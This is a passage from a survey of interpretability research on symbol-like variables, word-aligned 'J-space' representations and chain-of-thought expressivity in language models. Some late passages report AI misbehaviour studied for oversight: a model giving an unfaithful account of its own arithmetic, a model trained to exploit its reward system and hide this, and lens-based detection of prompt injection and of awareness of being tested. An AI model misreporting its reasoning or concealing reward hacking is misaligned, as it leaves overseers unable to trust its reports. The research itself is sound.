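The models used all three methods. With 20 groups in the list, a group's place determined the answer near the beginning and the end. In the middle, place accounted for only about 20 percent of the answers, and many of the others came from neighbouring groups. There the models depended more on the name and the direct pointer, whose signals stayed sharp. A formula that combined the three methods matched one model's output probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1. A formula that used place alone scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 from treating every answer as equally likely.

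The signal for place becomes less precise as the list grows, much as Smolensky expected. The other two signals are closer to the distinct, reusable parts that Fodor and Pylyshyn described. Since the models mix all three, neither view describes them fully.

### Three kinds of attention head in Llama3-70B

A binding ID marks which things belong together. To follow an abstract rule, a model also has to represent what part each thing plays, whatever the thing is. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied this in Llama3-70B, another open model from Meta. They gave it sequences like these (the words here are illustrative):

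- ABA: dog cup dog, tree lamp tree, sky pen …
- ABB: dog cup cup, tree lamp lamp, sky pen …

The right continuation is "sky" for ABA and "pen" for ABB. The researchers drew the words at random, so knowing which words usually occur together is no help. Llama3-70B got 95 percent right after two completed examples. According to Yang and colleagues, it works in three steps, each carried out by its own group of attention heads, the components that bring in information from other positions:

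1. In early layers, **symbol abstraction heads** work at the third word of each completed example. In "dog cup dog", the third word matches the first, so the heads' output marks it as an A. In "dog cup cup" it matches the second, so they mark it as a B. What they pass on is mainly the role and only partly the word.
2. In intermediate layers, **symbolic induction heads** work at the end of the sequence. They collect the roles of the third words in the completed examples and predict that the next word will have the same role, say A.
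3. In late layers, **retrieval heads** find the word that has role A in the unfinished example, "sky", and copy it to the output. Yang and colleagues compare this to a program following a pointer to a location in memory and fetching what is stored there.

The main evidence comes from a pair of sequences, "dog cup dog, tree lamp tree, sky pen" (ABA) and "cup dog dog, lamp tree tree, pen sky" (ABB). Both should continue with "sky", and in both the completed examples end in "dog" and "tree". But "dog" and "tree" have role A in the first sequence and role B in the second. Copying an activation from the ABB sequence to the ABA sequence would change nothing if the activation encoded only words. If it encodes roles, the copy should push the model towards "pen", which is the right answer to neither sequence.

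Yang and colleagues found that effect in early layers at the third word of each example, as the account of symbol abstraction heads predicts, and in intermediate layers at the end of the sequence, where the symbolic induction heads should be. To find the retrieval heads, they kept the rule the same and swapped the last two words. Late layers at the end of the sequence then had the strongest effect, so those layers carry the word itself.

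The attention patterns fit as well. At the third word, symbol abstraction heads drew mostly on the first word under ABA and on the second under ABB. Across many sequences, the first two groups of heads produced similar outputs mainly when the role was the same, while the retrieval heads did so mainly when the word was the same. When the researchers switched off the highest-scoring heads of each kind, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Switching off low-scoring heads in the same layers had no comparable effect until almost all heads in the model were off.

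Together these tests are strong evidence that the heads do this job, but they cover only one model and one task. Yang and colleagues also computed the head scores from only 20 prompts, all of which Llama3-70B had answered correctly, so the results don't show what happens in the 5 percent of cases where it fails. The outputs of the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads still contained some information about the particular words, so the roles were not perfectly abstract. Yang and colleagues think this might explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others even when the logical form is the same.

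### What makes a network learn roles

Llama3-70B may have learned roles because it was trained on an enormous amount of varied text, or because it is a transformer, which can compare tokens through attention. Li and Webb (2026) separated these explanations in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* by training small networks from scratch. Their standard network was a 12-layer transformer. Each prompt contained one complete ABA or ABB example and the first two tokens of the next, using arbitrary tokens such as "tok13" and "tok49".

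To test for a role variable, they changed the activation *z* at the third token of the example. Let *e*(A) be the average activation there over many ABA prompts, and *e*(B) the average over ABB prompts built from the same tokens. For an ABA prompt, the role swap is:

*z* ← *z* − *e*(A) + *e*(B)

They applied it in every layer at once and, for ABB prompts, exchanged *e*(A) and *e*(B). Because both averages come from the same tokens, the token information in them cancels and only the difference in role remains. The **flip rate** is the fraction of prompts for which the network then gives exactly the answer the opposite rule requires. Li and Webb measured it on prompts with fresh tokens, normally at the point in training when a network first reached 95 percent accuracy.

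| What they varied | Flip rate with less varied data | Flip rate with more varied data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | near 0% with 200 | 100% from 100,000 |
| Share of tokens tied to one role | near 0% with all tokens tied | 98% with none tied |
| Vocabulary size (2 rules) | 0% with 50 tokens, 5% with 100 | close to 100% from 500 |
| Number of rules (100 tokens) | 5% with 2 | 95% with 10 |

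The result for the number of examples is the least surprising, because networks trained on 200 examples memorised them and failed on new prompts, so there was no general method to find. The result for tied tokens is more informative. Some tokens occurred only as A and others only as B during training, so a network could succeed by learning each token's usual role. Networks scored near the maximum on ordinary test prompts with or without tied tokens, but tying the tokens reduced the flip rate almost to zero.

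Li and Webb then reversed the roles, so tokens that had always been A now appeared as B. A network that has learned the rule should be unaffected. When all tokens were tied, the networks failed with a vocabulary of 100 but passed with a much larger one, a difference the ordinary test could not have revealed. The larger vocabulary presumably helped because learning thousands of separate associations is harder than learning one rule.

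Some networks changed their method late in training. With vocabularies of 50 and 100 tokens, the standard transformer first reached high accuracy with a flip rate near zero, which rose sharply only after much more training. With 50 tokens, the flip rate took about 6.5 times as long to rise as accuracy did. Accuracy barely changed during this switch, so someone who watched only accuracy would have missed it. A smaller transformer, with 2 layers and about half a million parameters instead of 86 million, already had a flip rate of 96 percent when its accuracy converged. Li and Webb suggest that the smaller model lacked the capacity for the statistical shortcut.

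Architecture mattered much less. Li and Webb removed three features of the transformer that might help with symbols, one at a time, and flip rates stayed between about 90 and 100 percent. They also trained a plain multilayer perceptron, which has no attention and receives all the tokens as one long vector. It reached 100 percent in all five runs but needed about 40,000 training steps, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. The variety of the data affected its flip rates and its failures on reversed roles in much the same way as it affected the transformer's.

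They repeated the experiment with a binding task, in which a sequence such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" should continue with "tall". Swapping binding IDs flipped the answer in 100 percent of cases when any token could be a name or an attribute, and in 44 percent when each token was fixed as one or the other. With a vocabulary of only 5 tokens, the rate was 23 percent. Transformers and multilayer perceptrons both reached 100 percent with varied data.

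Two networks can both have high flip rates and still work differently. The small transformers developed symbol abstraction heads like those in Llama3-70B, but not symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. At the last position, their early layers store the two tokens of the unfinished example in separate subspaces, one for role A and one for role B. Later layers apply the rule by rotating these subspaces, depending on the rule, so that the right token ends up where the output matrix reads it. Consistent with this, a simple classifier trained on ABA prompts and tested on ABB prompts tracked a token's role in the earliest layers, and from layer 7 on tracked whether the token was the right answer. Nobody yet knows how the multilayer perceptron applies the rule. It has no separate activation for the third token, so Li and Webb had to apply the role swap to its whole hidden state, which is a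 less precise test.

Yang and colleagues see their findings as partial support for the old claim that reasoning needs symbols, learned or innate. Li and Webb qualify that claim by showing that a network can score almost perfectly on familiar material without a role variable. In their experiments, the variable mattered when a change in the material broke the shortcut. This fits the systematicity argument in one respect, since reusable parts went together with systematic behaviour, but the evidence comes from small networks on two artificial tasks.

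### Adding without carrying

Arithmetic looks like the best place to find schoolbook symbols, because people do it with digits and explicit rules. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59 when it answers directly. They used circuit tracing, which follows how readable features of the activations influence one another from layer to layer. The model did not add the 6 and the 9, write down 5 and carry 1. It used two paths in parallel:

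- An approximate path combines rough quantities, such as something near 40 with something near 60, and arrives at about 92.
- A last-digit path combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and determines that the sum ends in 5.

Together these give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The approximate path can be quite inaccurate, because any estimate that is off by less than 5 still leads to the right answer.

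When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the carry method, saying it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is a good explanation of how to add 36 and 59, but it is not a **faithful explanation**, meaning one that correctly states what produced the behaviour. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do the sums internally without such guidance. In the terms used here, the carried 1 had an interface role but no computational role.

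The difference matters for predicting errors. A pupil who forgets to carry gets 85 and would never get 105. A system that works like these two paths could give 85 if its estimate is too low, or 105 if its estimate is too high. A supervisor who believed the model's explanation would not expect 105.

Other work has found geometric codes for numbers that would support this kind of calculation. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers as a generalised helix. Part of the code grows steadily with the number, like the height of a spiral staircase. The rest places the number *a* on circles with different periods *T*, using the coordinates cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*). Interventions showed that the helix strongly affects addition and subtraction and also plays a part in multiplication, integer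 division and modular arithmetic.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by a "Clock" algorithm, which combines angles. On a circle of period 10, each step of 1 is 36 degrees. To add 36 and 59, the algorithm places 36 at the same position as 6, which is 216 degrees, and 59 at the same position as 9, which is 324 degrees. The angles add up to 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180 degrees. The full turn doesn't change the position, so the result is at 180 degrees, the position of 5, which is the last digit of 95.

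The interpretability company Goodfire describes an addition module of this sort that computes a sum modulo several numbers in parallel. For 6 + 8, it gets 0 modulo 2, 4 modulo 5 and 4 modulo 10, and represents each result on its own circle. Circles with longer periods would determine the size of the sum.

A model could also add by using only the linear part of the code, which grows steadily with the number. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the circles make the result more accurate. Preliminary tests on GPT-J, one of the models they studied, indicate that addition without the circles would be much worse because the linear part is noisy. They compare this with people's preference for digits over slide rules, and they note that decimal digits are also a helix code, with periods of 10, 100 and so on, as on a mechanical odometer, where each digit is a position on a wheel. So the models have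 something that functions like a last digit, although they have no written numeral for it and don't carry.

### Symbols that can be half changed

All the variables in these experiments are vectors, which can be changed by any amount. A researcher can add half the difference between role A and role B. Ordinary symbols don't allow this, since no letter is halfway between A and B. If symbols have to be discrete tokens, this looks like a reason not to call these variables symbols.

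However, a code with continuous values can still be symbolic. The voltage in a computer's circuits can also take intermediate values, but engineers treat it as a 0 or a 1 because the next component responds in the same way to every voltage within a certain range, which removes small errors. The equivalent test for a network is whether later layers respond to a slightly altered A as they would to the original. The evidence on this is incomplete. Binding IDs work reliably when they are far apart and fail when they are close, so small differences between them do matter. Li and Webb's flip rate comes from complete swaps, so it doesn't show how the network responds to partial ones. They could repeat the experiment with a tenth of the swap, two tenths and so on. A sudden change in the answers at some point would suggest that the network treats roles as discrete, while a gradual change in its output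 probabilities would suggest a graded quantity like the count that Grant and colleagues found.

Symbols must also combine by rules that depend on their form and not on what they stand for. The role variables do well on this condition, because the swap works on tokens that weren't used to compute the averages, though the traces of particular words in Llama3-70B's heads count somewhat against them. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) use three tests that are helpful here: whether a compact mechanism tracks an ability, whether intervening on the mechanism changes the behaviour, and whether the mechanism "screens off" the underlying details, so that someone who knows its state can predict the output without the weights. Yang and colleagues' heads pass the first two tests, but they do not fully pass the third if the leftover word information affects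 the answers.

The variables are also very simple. The choice between ABA and ABB has only two possible values, and a binding ID joins one thing to another. Newell and Simon required a symbol system to be able to build new expressions without practical limit, and Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument is about thoughts with parts inside parts, as in "Ann believes that John loves Mary". None of these experiments tested such nested structures. It is therefore fair to call the variables "symbol-like", but calling them a "symbol system" would go well beyond the evidence.

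These variables play a role in the computation, because changing them changes the answers. But researchers named them, and already had roles A and B in mind when they wrote the prompts. An interchange intervention needs a pair of inputs that differ in the variable being tested, so it can confirm a variable that somebody has thought of but is much less useful for finding one that nobody has suspected.

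## Word-like representations in silent reasoning

Researchers can look for variables that nobody has thought of by turning an activation into a list of words. The simplest method is the **logit lens**, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. A researcher takes the residual stream partway through a transformer, applies the unembedding as if the model had stopped at that layer, and reads the highest-scoring tokens. The calculation is possible at any layer, but the words make sense only where the coordinates mean roughly what they do at the end of the model, which is more often true in late layers than in early ones.

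Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, called the logit lens useful but brittle. They trained a correction for each layer, the tuned lens, which brings the reading closer to the model's final prediction. This is a drawback for studying silent reasoning, because the lens can show the final answer in place of the intermediate steps. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried both lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a prompt whose answer, "red", depended on first identifying the planet as Mars. The tuned lens showed "red" from about 38 percent of the way through the model. The logit lens did show "Mars", but only in later layers, and in earlier layers it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

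### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, wanted a list of the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say at some point, whether or not it is about to say them. Their **Jacobian lens**, or J-lens, works in three steps:

1. Run the model on about 1,000 texts. For each position *t*, calculate how a tiny change to the activation at layer *n* would change the final activation at that position and at every later one. These derivatives form a matrix called a Jacobian.
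2. Average the matrices over all positions and texts. This gives one matrix, *J*ₙ, for each layer.
3. To read an activation *h*ₙ, multiply it by *J*ₙ, apply the model's own normalisation and unembedding (*U*), and sort the tokens by score.

In symbols:

*J*ₙ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*n*, *t*) over all texts and all *t*′ ≥ *t*

lens(*h*ₙ) = softmax(*U* · norm(*J*ₙ*h*ₙ))

The softmax turns scores into probabilities. If *J*ₙ left every activation unchanged, the result would be the logit lens.

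The averaging matters because a derivative from a single text mixes a concept's general effect on the model's output with effects specific to how that text uses the concept. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small push along some direction raises the score of "spider" by 2 in each of three texts. It also raises "8" by 3 in a question about legs, "silk" by 3 in an article about cloth, and "Marvel" by 3 in a comic-book review. "Spider" ranks second in each text but first in the average, because its average increase is 2, while each of the other words rises in only one text and averages 1.

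The average also covers later positions. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside assessment that Anthropic requested, illustrates why this helps. When a model reads the name Michael Jordan, it retrieves the fact that he played basketball before that fact is needed. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word, so the logit lens can easily miss it, but the model may well output it later. The reviewer attributes most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens to this coverage of later positions.

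Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts for which they knew the unspoken intermediate concept. The J-lens recovered the concept most reliably in all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step factual questions and for passages that evoke a concept without naming it. Ten texts were enough for the J-lens to outperform the other two. It was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, as might be expected, since it averages away the immediate context.

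### The J-space

At each layer, the J-lens assigns every token in the vocabulary a direction in the activation space. There are more tokens than dimensions, so with enough of these directions one could reproduce practically any activation, and it would mean little to say that an activation was made of words. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the **J-space** as the points that a few word directions can reach:

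*a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ₖ*v*ₖ, where no *a* is negative

Each *v* is a word direction, and *k* is usually 25 or less. Suppose three word directions are drawn on a sheet of paper as rays from the centre. If *k* is 1, only points on the rays belong to the J-space. If *k* is 2, the wedges between the rays belong to it too. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest point in the J-space, and the rest is the difference between the two. The larger *k* is, the more of any activation counts as word-like, and Gurnee and colleagues admit that their choice of *k* is somewhat arbitrary. When they set *k* to the number of words typically active at a layer, the J-space accounted for at most 10 percent of the variance in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations, after they subtracted what random directions would explain.

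### Reporting a thought and holding one in mind

Most of the experiments swap one word for another. The researchers measure how much of each word's direction an activation contains, exchange the two amounts, and let the model continue with everything else unchanged. In one experiment, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the J-lens, and the model answered "Soccer". When the researchers swapped soccer for rugby, it answered "Rugby".

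That result is close to guaranteed, because the lens picks out directions that make the model say words. So the researchers also found a **concept vector**, a direction associated with a named concept, without using the lens. They recorded the activation after a request to talk about the concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. Then they split this vector into its J-space component and the rest, and tried the swap with each part. They later ran a similar test on two-step questions, where the swapped concept was an intermediate step the model never wrote down.

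| What the researchers swapped | Naming a silently chosen item: new item among the top five outputs | Two-step questions: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Word directions from the J-lens | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the concept vector | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space component accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the concept vectors' variance in the first test and roughly 10 to 15 percent in the second, yet it produced most of the effect. The bottom row suggests that the rest of each vector worked mainly by causing later layers to write the concept back into the J-space.

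The model can also bring a word into the J-space on request. The researchers told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the top word in several layers was "orange", though the model copied the sentence without mentioning fruit. When the silent task was to work out 3² − 2, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. But telling the model to ignore a concept reduced its presence without removing it, and telling it "don't think about" the concept left it almost as present as mentioning it with no instruction.

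A related experiment separates a word from the thing it describes. The researchers showed the model a piece of JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was Python. They tracked the word "python" in the J-lens and the output of a **probe**, a small classifier trained to predict a named concept from activations. They had removed the probe's J-space component. They ran the same test for verb tense, part of speech and capital letters. The instruction typically raised the word's J-lens reading by several standard deviations but left the probe within about one standard deviation of its baseline. Text that had the property moved the probe by three to six standard deviations. A supervisor who sees "python" in a J-lens reading would therefore need to know whether the model is reading Python or may only have been asked to imagine it.

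### Intermediate steps

The best evidence that word directions take part in reasoning comes from words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", and the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the answer became "6". They tested 50 such two-step prompts, with randomly chosen replacements of the same kind. The swap produced the matching answer in 70 percent of trials on both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54 percent on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

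The model might not use an intermediate step at all. "France" and "Paris" might both contain a general French direction, which the model combines with "capital city" to get the answer, so swapping France would really be swapping Paris. In that case, both swaps should begin to work at about the same depth. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier, which persuaded the outside reviewer that the model does use the intermediate. The reviewer's own replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba, gave less clear results, and for some prompts the two swaps worked about equally well.

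In longer calculations, the J-lens shows the intermediate results in order. Opus 4.5 correctly calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 as 49. In the last third of its layers, the top J-lens result was first 21, then 42 about eight layers later (on a scale of 100), and 49 only in the final layers. The J-lens also shows words the model plans to use. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," it showed "fight" before the model had begun the next line, which ended in "the coming fight". When "fight" was replaced with "light" inside the model, the line ended in "the morning light", so the planned rhyme also determined the word before it.

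A model can use the same word-like representation to answer different questions. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers replaced the direction for France with the one for China in the model's activations. They did this on prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model answered Beijing, Chinese and Asia. The paper argues that this edit would have changed at most one answer if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question. That claim is too strong, because a direction averaged over many contexts could overlap with several copies at once. But the model's weights also suggest a shared code. In the middle layers, the feed-forward networks amplified word directions roughly ten times as strongly as random ones. When the researchers switched off the 1 percent of middle-layer attention heads that best copy word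 directions between positions, the rate at which the model could report a concept planted in its activations fell from 54 to 9 percent. Switching off random heads did not cause a similar drop.

The full test of reuse covered sixteen kinds of question and 192 swaps. Only 76 swaps gave the intended answer, or 101 at double strength. Success depended heavily on the subject, with 42 of 48 swaps working for countries and none of 48 for number words at normal strength. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the J-lens before the swap. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or uses directions that the number words don't match. The helical number codes that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in other models would fit the second explanation.

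### What continues without the J-space

In some tasks, a model uses information without going through the word for it. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped Spanish for French in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked for the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when a French sentence interrupted the text. "Spanish" was about equally common in the J-lens in every task, so a supervisor who saw the word there could not have told whether the model was using it.

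In another case, the model had to track how many characters each line contained to continue a text with lines of fixed width. While it did so, the J-lens showed no numbers at all, and swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the width of a 46-character line, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from "46" to "65". When they asked for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S".

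To suppress the J-space more generally, they removed the ten most active word directions at every position across a band of layers. They spared any word among the model's ten likeliest next tokens, so that the model could still say what it was about to say. The damage was selective:

- Multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification, judgements of grammar and finding an answer in a passage were almost unaffected.
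- Two-step reasoning fell almost to zero under the heaviest suppression.
- Summaries, translation, analogies, sonnets, a letter-substitution cipher and open trivia questions fell well below the level of an intact Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that survive, but some recall evidently depends on the J-space. On trivia questions, the model could still pick an answer from a list but did much worse when it had to produce one. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered at once, presumably because the text held the intermediate results.

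These experiments bear directly on whether capable systems need symbols. Models use a small, word-aligned part of the activation when they must apply an intermediate result to a question that could have been about almost anything. They write fluently and perform other practised tasks largely without it. The word directions therefore serve both as part of the computation and as an interface, which Kambhampati and colleagues saw little reason to expect of a machine's own abstractions. Language models are the most favourable case, since they learn from human text and can act only by producing tokens. Gurnee and colleagues predict that models able to generate images could develop a visual part of the same shared code.

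The boundary between flexible and automatic tasks is less clear than the examples suggest. Gurnee and colleagues picked tasks that looked clearly flexible or clearly automatic, and they cannot predict whether a new task will need the J-space. They also suggest that "automatic" processing in a language model could be defined as processing that does not need the J-space. The claim that automatic tasks do not need it would then be true by definition.

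### Capacity, layers and discreteness

The J-space behaves this way only in layers between about 38 and 92 percent of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. In earlier layers, J-lens readings are mostly noise. Within this range, the same words tend to persist from one token to the next. In later layers, the readings switch to whatever word the model is about to produce.

To measure capacity, the researchers added word directions to a reconstruction of the activation until another one improved it no more than a random direction would. The median within the band was about 25 words, but this overstates the number of separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present at any moment across the whole band, and only one or two in a single layer. When all the words belonged to one category, nearly the entire 80-word list was present after the first few items,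 including words the model had not yet reached. The J-space apparently represented the category as a whole, spread over its members. When the list moved on to another category, the earlier one cleared within a few words.

The study was guided by global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that specialised processes in the brain share information by placing it in a common workspace of limited capacity. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of that theory, agree in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the J-space functions similarly, making a small selection of contents available for report, reasoning and control. Human working memory has only three or four slots by most estimates, but they suspect that the figure of 25 for the J-space counts several facets of the same thought. They add that loops in the brain can sustain a thought,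 whereas a transformer processes each token in one pass, though its successive layers may partly make up for this. These comparisons don't settle whether the model experiences anything, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that.

Dehaene and Naccache also proposed tests from psychology, one of which asks a subject to avoid an obvious answer. The researchers gave the model a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and asked it to name either the country or a different one. When they removed the word direction for France from the early part of the band, the model could still name France, but it became about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid it. Removing the direction in late layers made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction. The direction seems to represent information about the sentence at first and a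 plan to say the word later.

Another experiment resembles the partial swaps that Li and Webb have yet to try on their role variables. The researchers replaced a country's name with a blend of two countries' embeddings and gradually varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the blend. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and jumped between them at a threshold, as we would expect if later layers treat the country as a discrete choice. They measured this without the J-lens, so the lens did not create the jump. Activity outside the J-space also jumped, though somewhat less sharply, so the effect is not limited to word directions.

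Dehaene and Naccache see another sign of discreteness in the "spiky" J-lens scores, where a few words score far above the rest. They would expect this pattern from a continuous system that imitates discrete symbols. It is weaker evidence than the threshold, because any detector that rarely activates also produces spiky scores. The J-lens also doesn't show how words combine. It could list "John", "loves" and "Mary" without showing who loves whom. The model may bind its words together with something like the tags that Feng and Steinhardt found, but the list would not show this.

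### Missing words, early layers and small models

The J-lens can name only concepts that are single tokens. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words and "blackmail" as the fragment "black", while an idea with no short name may not appear. Gurnee and colleagues tried a variant that finds a direction for each of about 12,700 common words by averaging activations from passages that lead up to the word. This variant handles words of several tokens about as well as short ones, but it sometimes jumps to the final answer, as the tuned lens does. Even with single tokens, some J-lens readings make no sense, and the researchers have not measured how often this happens.

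They also left open whether early layers lack word-like content or whether the lens fails to detect it. *R-Lens* (2026) gives fairly clear evidence that early layers do contain such content. The R-lens changes how the derivatives are calculated, for instance by treating the divisor in normalisation as constant, so that fewer errors build up on the way back from the last layer. In a question about the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2 and the J-lens only at layer 14. The R-lens's advantage was greatest on the largest model tested, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and absent on the smallest ones. On most models, removing its directions also reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens's. The lower edge of the band therefore depends partly on the lens used, although the threshold for blended countries shows that something does change there.

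Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, extended this approach with the J++ lens. It sorts activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster, and learns how to weight the Jacobians, mostly by discarding the noisy ones. It also adopts the R-lens's changes and filters out spurious words. In preliminary tests, it found intermediate concepts more reliably than either earlier lens.

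Results on other models are mixed. The outside reviewer's team reproduced several of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B with a lens built from only 25 texts. They also found that Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" appeared when the model read ambiguous sentences, and that suppressing these tokens seemed to make the model worse at working out the context. *The Jacobian lens*, a chapter of an online tutorial, reports that the J-lens beat the logit lens on a model with 0.8 billion parameters. But both lenses scored close to zero on poetry and association, where a score of 1 would mean always ranking the right concept first.

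*J-Lens*, a blog post by a self-described beginner, reports that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers tested of GPT-2 small and in 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium, and that more data did not help. The post mainly measured how well each lens predicted the next token, and Gurnee and colleagues also found the J-lens worst at this. The J-lens also did worse at predicting the five tokens after that, which counts more against a method designed to look ahead. Neither measure tests whether the lens finds unspoken intermediate steps, and models this small may have few of them.

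For supervision, the J-lens is most useful when it suggests something nobody had thought to look for. In one audit, Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results and ignored them in its answer. While the model read the results, the J-lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", and the reviewer says they would not have thought of a prompt injection without it. In a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and hide this, the J-lens showed "reward" and "bias" even before the model answered unrelated questions. The logit lens showed neither word. Gurnee and colleagues also used the J-lens to look for unspoken awareness of being tested, and trained a model on what it would say if asked to reflect.

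The reviewer expects false positives and would treat a reading from the lens as a hypothesis to check by other means. A reader who commented on the review tested the lens as a detector on a smaller Qwen model that had learned to follow hints without mentioning them. The lens scored 0.746 and a simple word-counting method scored 0.690. The difference was below the threshold the tester had set in advance for an improvement.

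## Reasoning written as text, code and formal proof

When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the word directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, its performance on mathematics fell much less if it could write out its steps than if it had to answer at once. Researchers call the text a language model writes before its answer its **chain of thought**. Developers train models to write long chains of thought because this helps them solve hard problems, and supervisors read the chains to find out what a model is doing and why. The text might help the model without meaning what it appears to mean, in which case it would be of little use to a supervisor.

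### Why writing adds computing power

A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token. A model with 32 layers has to produce an output after the 32nd, however hard the question is. Within those layers, information only moves upwards. Layer 10 at one position can use what layer 9 produced at earlier positions, but nothing layer 30 computes can get back to layer 1.

A model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate results. Each token it writes enters again at the first layer, and every later position can attend to it. The model therefore gets another full pass through its layers, starting from a result it already has. The text also serves as a memory that grows with the problem.

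A shell game with five cups shows the difference. The cups stand in a row, the ball starts under the cup in position 2, and someone swaps two cups at a time:

| Swap | Position of the ball, as written down |
|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 4 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 |
| 4 and 5 | 5 |
| 1 and 5 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 4 |

To write each number, the model needs only the previous number and the next swap. A few layers can compute this, and the model can continue for as long as there is room for more text.

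A model that must answer immediately has to process all the swaps within its layers. If it followed the ball swap by swap, it would need at least one layer for each. A faster method works out the combined effect of each pair of swaps, handling all the pairs at the same time, then combines the results in pairs until one is left. Six swaps take three rounds, a thousand take ten and a million take twenty. The number of rounds still grows slowly with the number of swaps, while the number of layers is fixed.

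Complexity theorists describe the limit with a class of circuits called TC⁰. *Let Me Think!* (2025) defines these as circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, each with any number of inputs. A circuit may get wider as the input gets longer, but not deeper. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside this class. This limit doesn't rule out sorting lists or multiplying and dividing whole numbers, since *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) notes that TC⁰ circuits can do both.

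The cup problem belongs to a class called NC¹, whose circuits may get slowly deeper as the input grows. In the 1980s David Barrington proved that combining rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. (The example has five cups because rearrangements of four or fewer objects have a simpler structure that TC⁰ circuits can exploit.) So if TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, as theorists widely believe, no transformer of fixed depth can follow the ball through arbitrarily many swaps without writing anything down. *Let Me Think!* uses a similar argument for deciding whether a path connects two points in a network.

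How much a transformer gains depends on how much it writes:

| Steps written, for an input of length *n* | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Nothing beyond L, the problems that need very little memory |
| Proportional to *n* | All regular languages, meaning anything a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise, but nothing beyond the context-sensitive languages |
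| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly P, the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

Tracking the ball under the cups needs a machine with only five states, one for each position of the ball, so a number of steps proportional to the number of swaps is enough. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved the results for logarithmic and linear numbers of steps in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), and *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) also credits them with the exact match to P. In the proofs, the transformer typically imitates a simpler machine and writes tokens that record the machine's state and the contents of its tape. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer with *T* written steps can compute any function that a circuit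 with *T* gates can. Roughly, the model can evaluate one gate per token and look up the values of earlier gates in the text.

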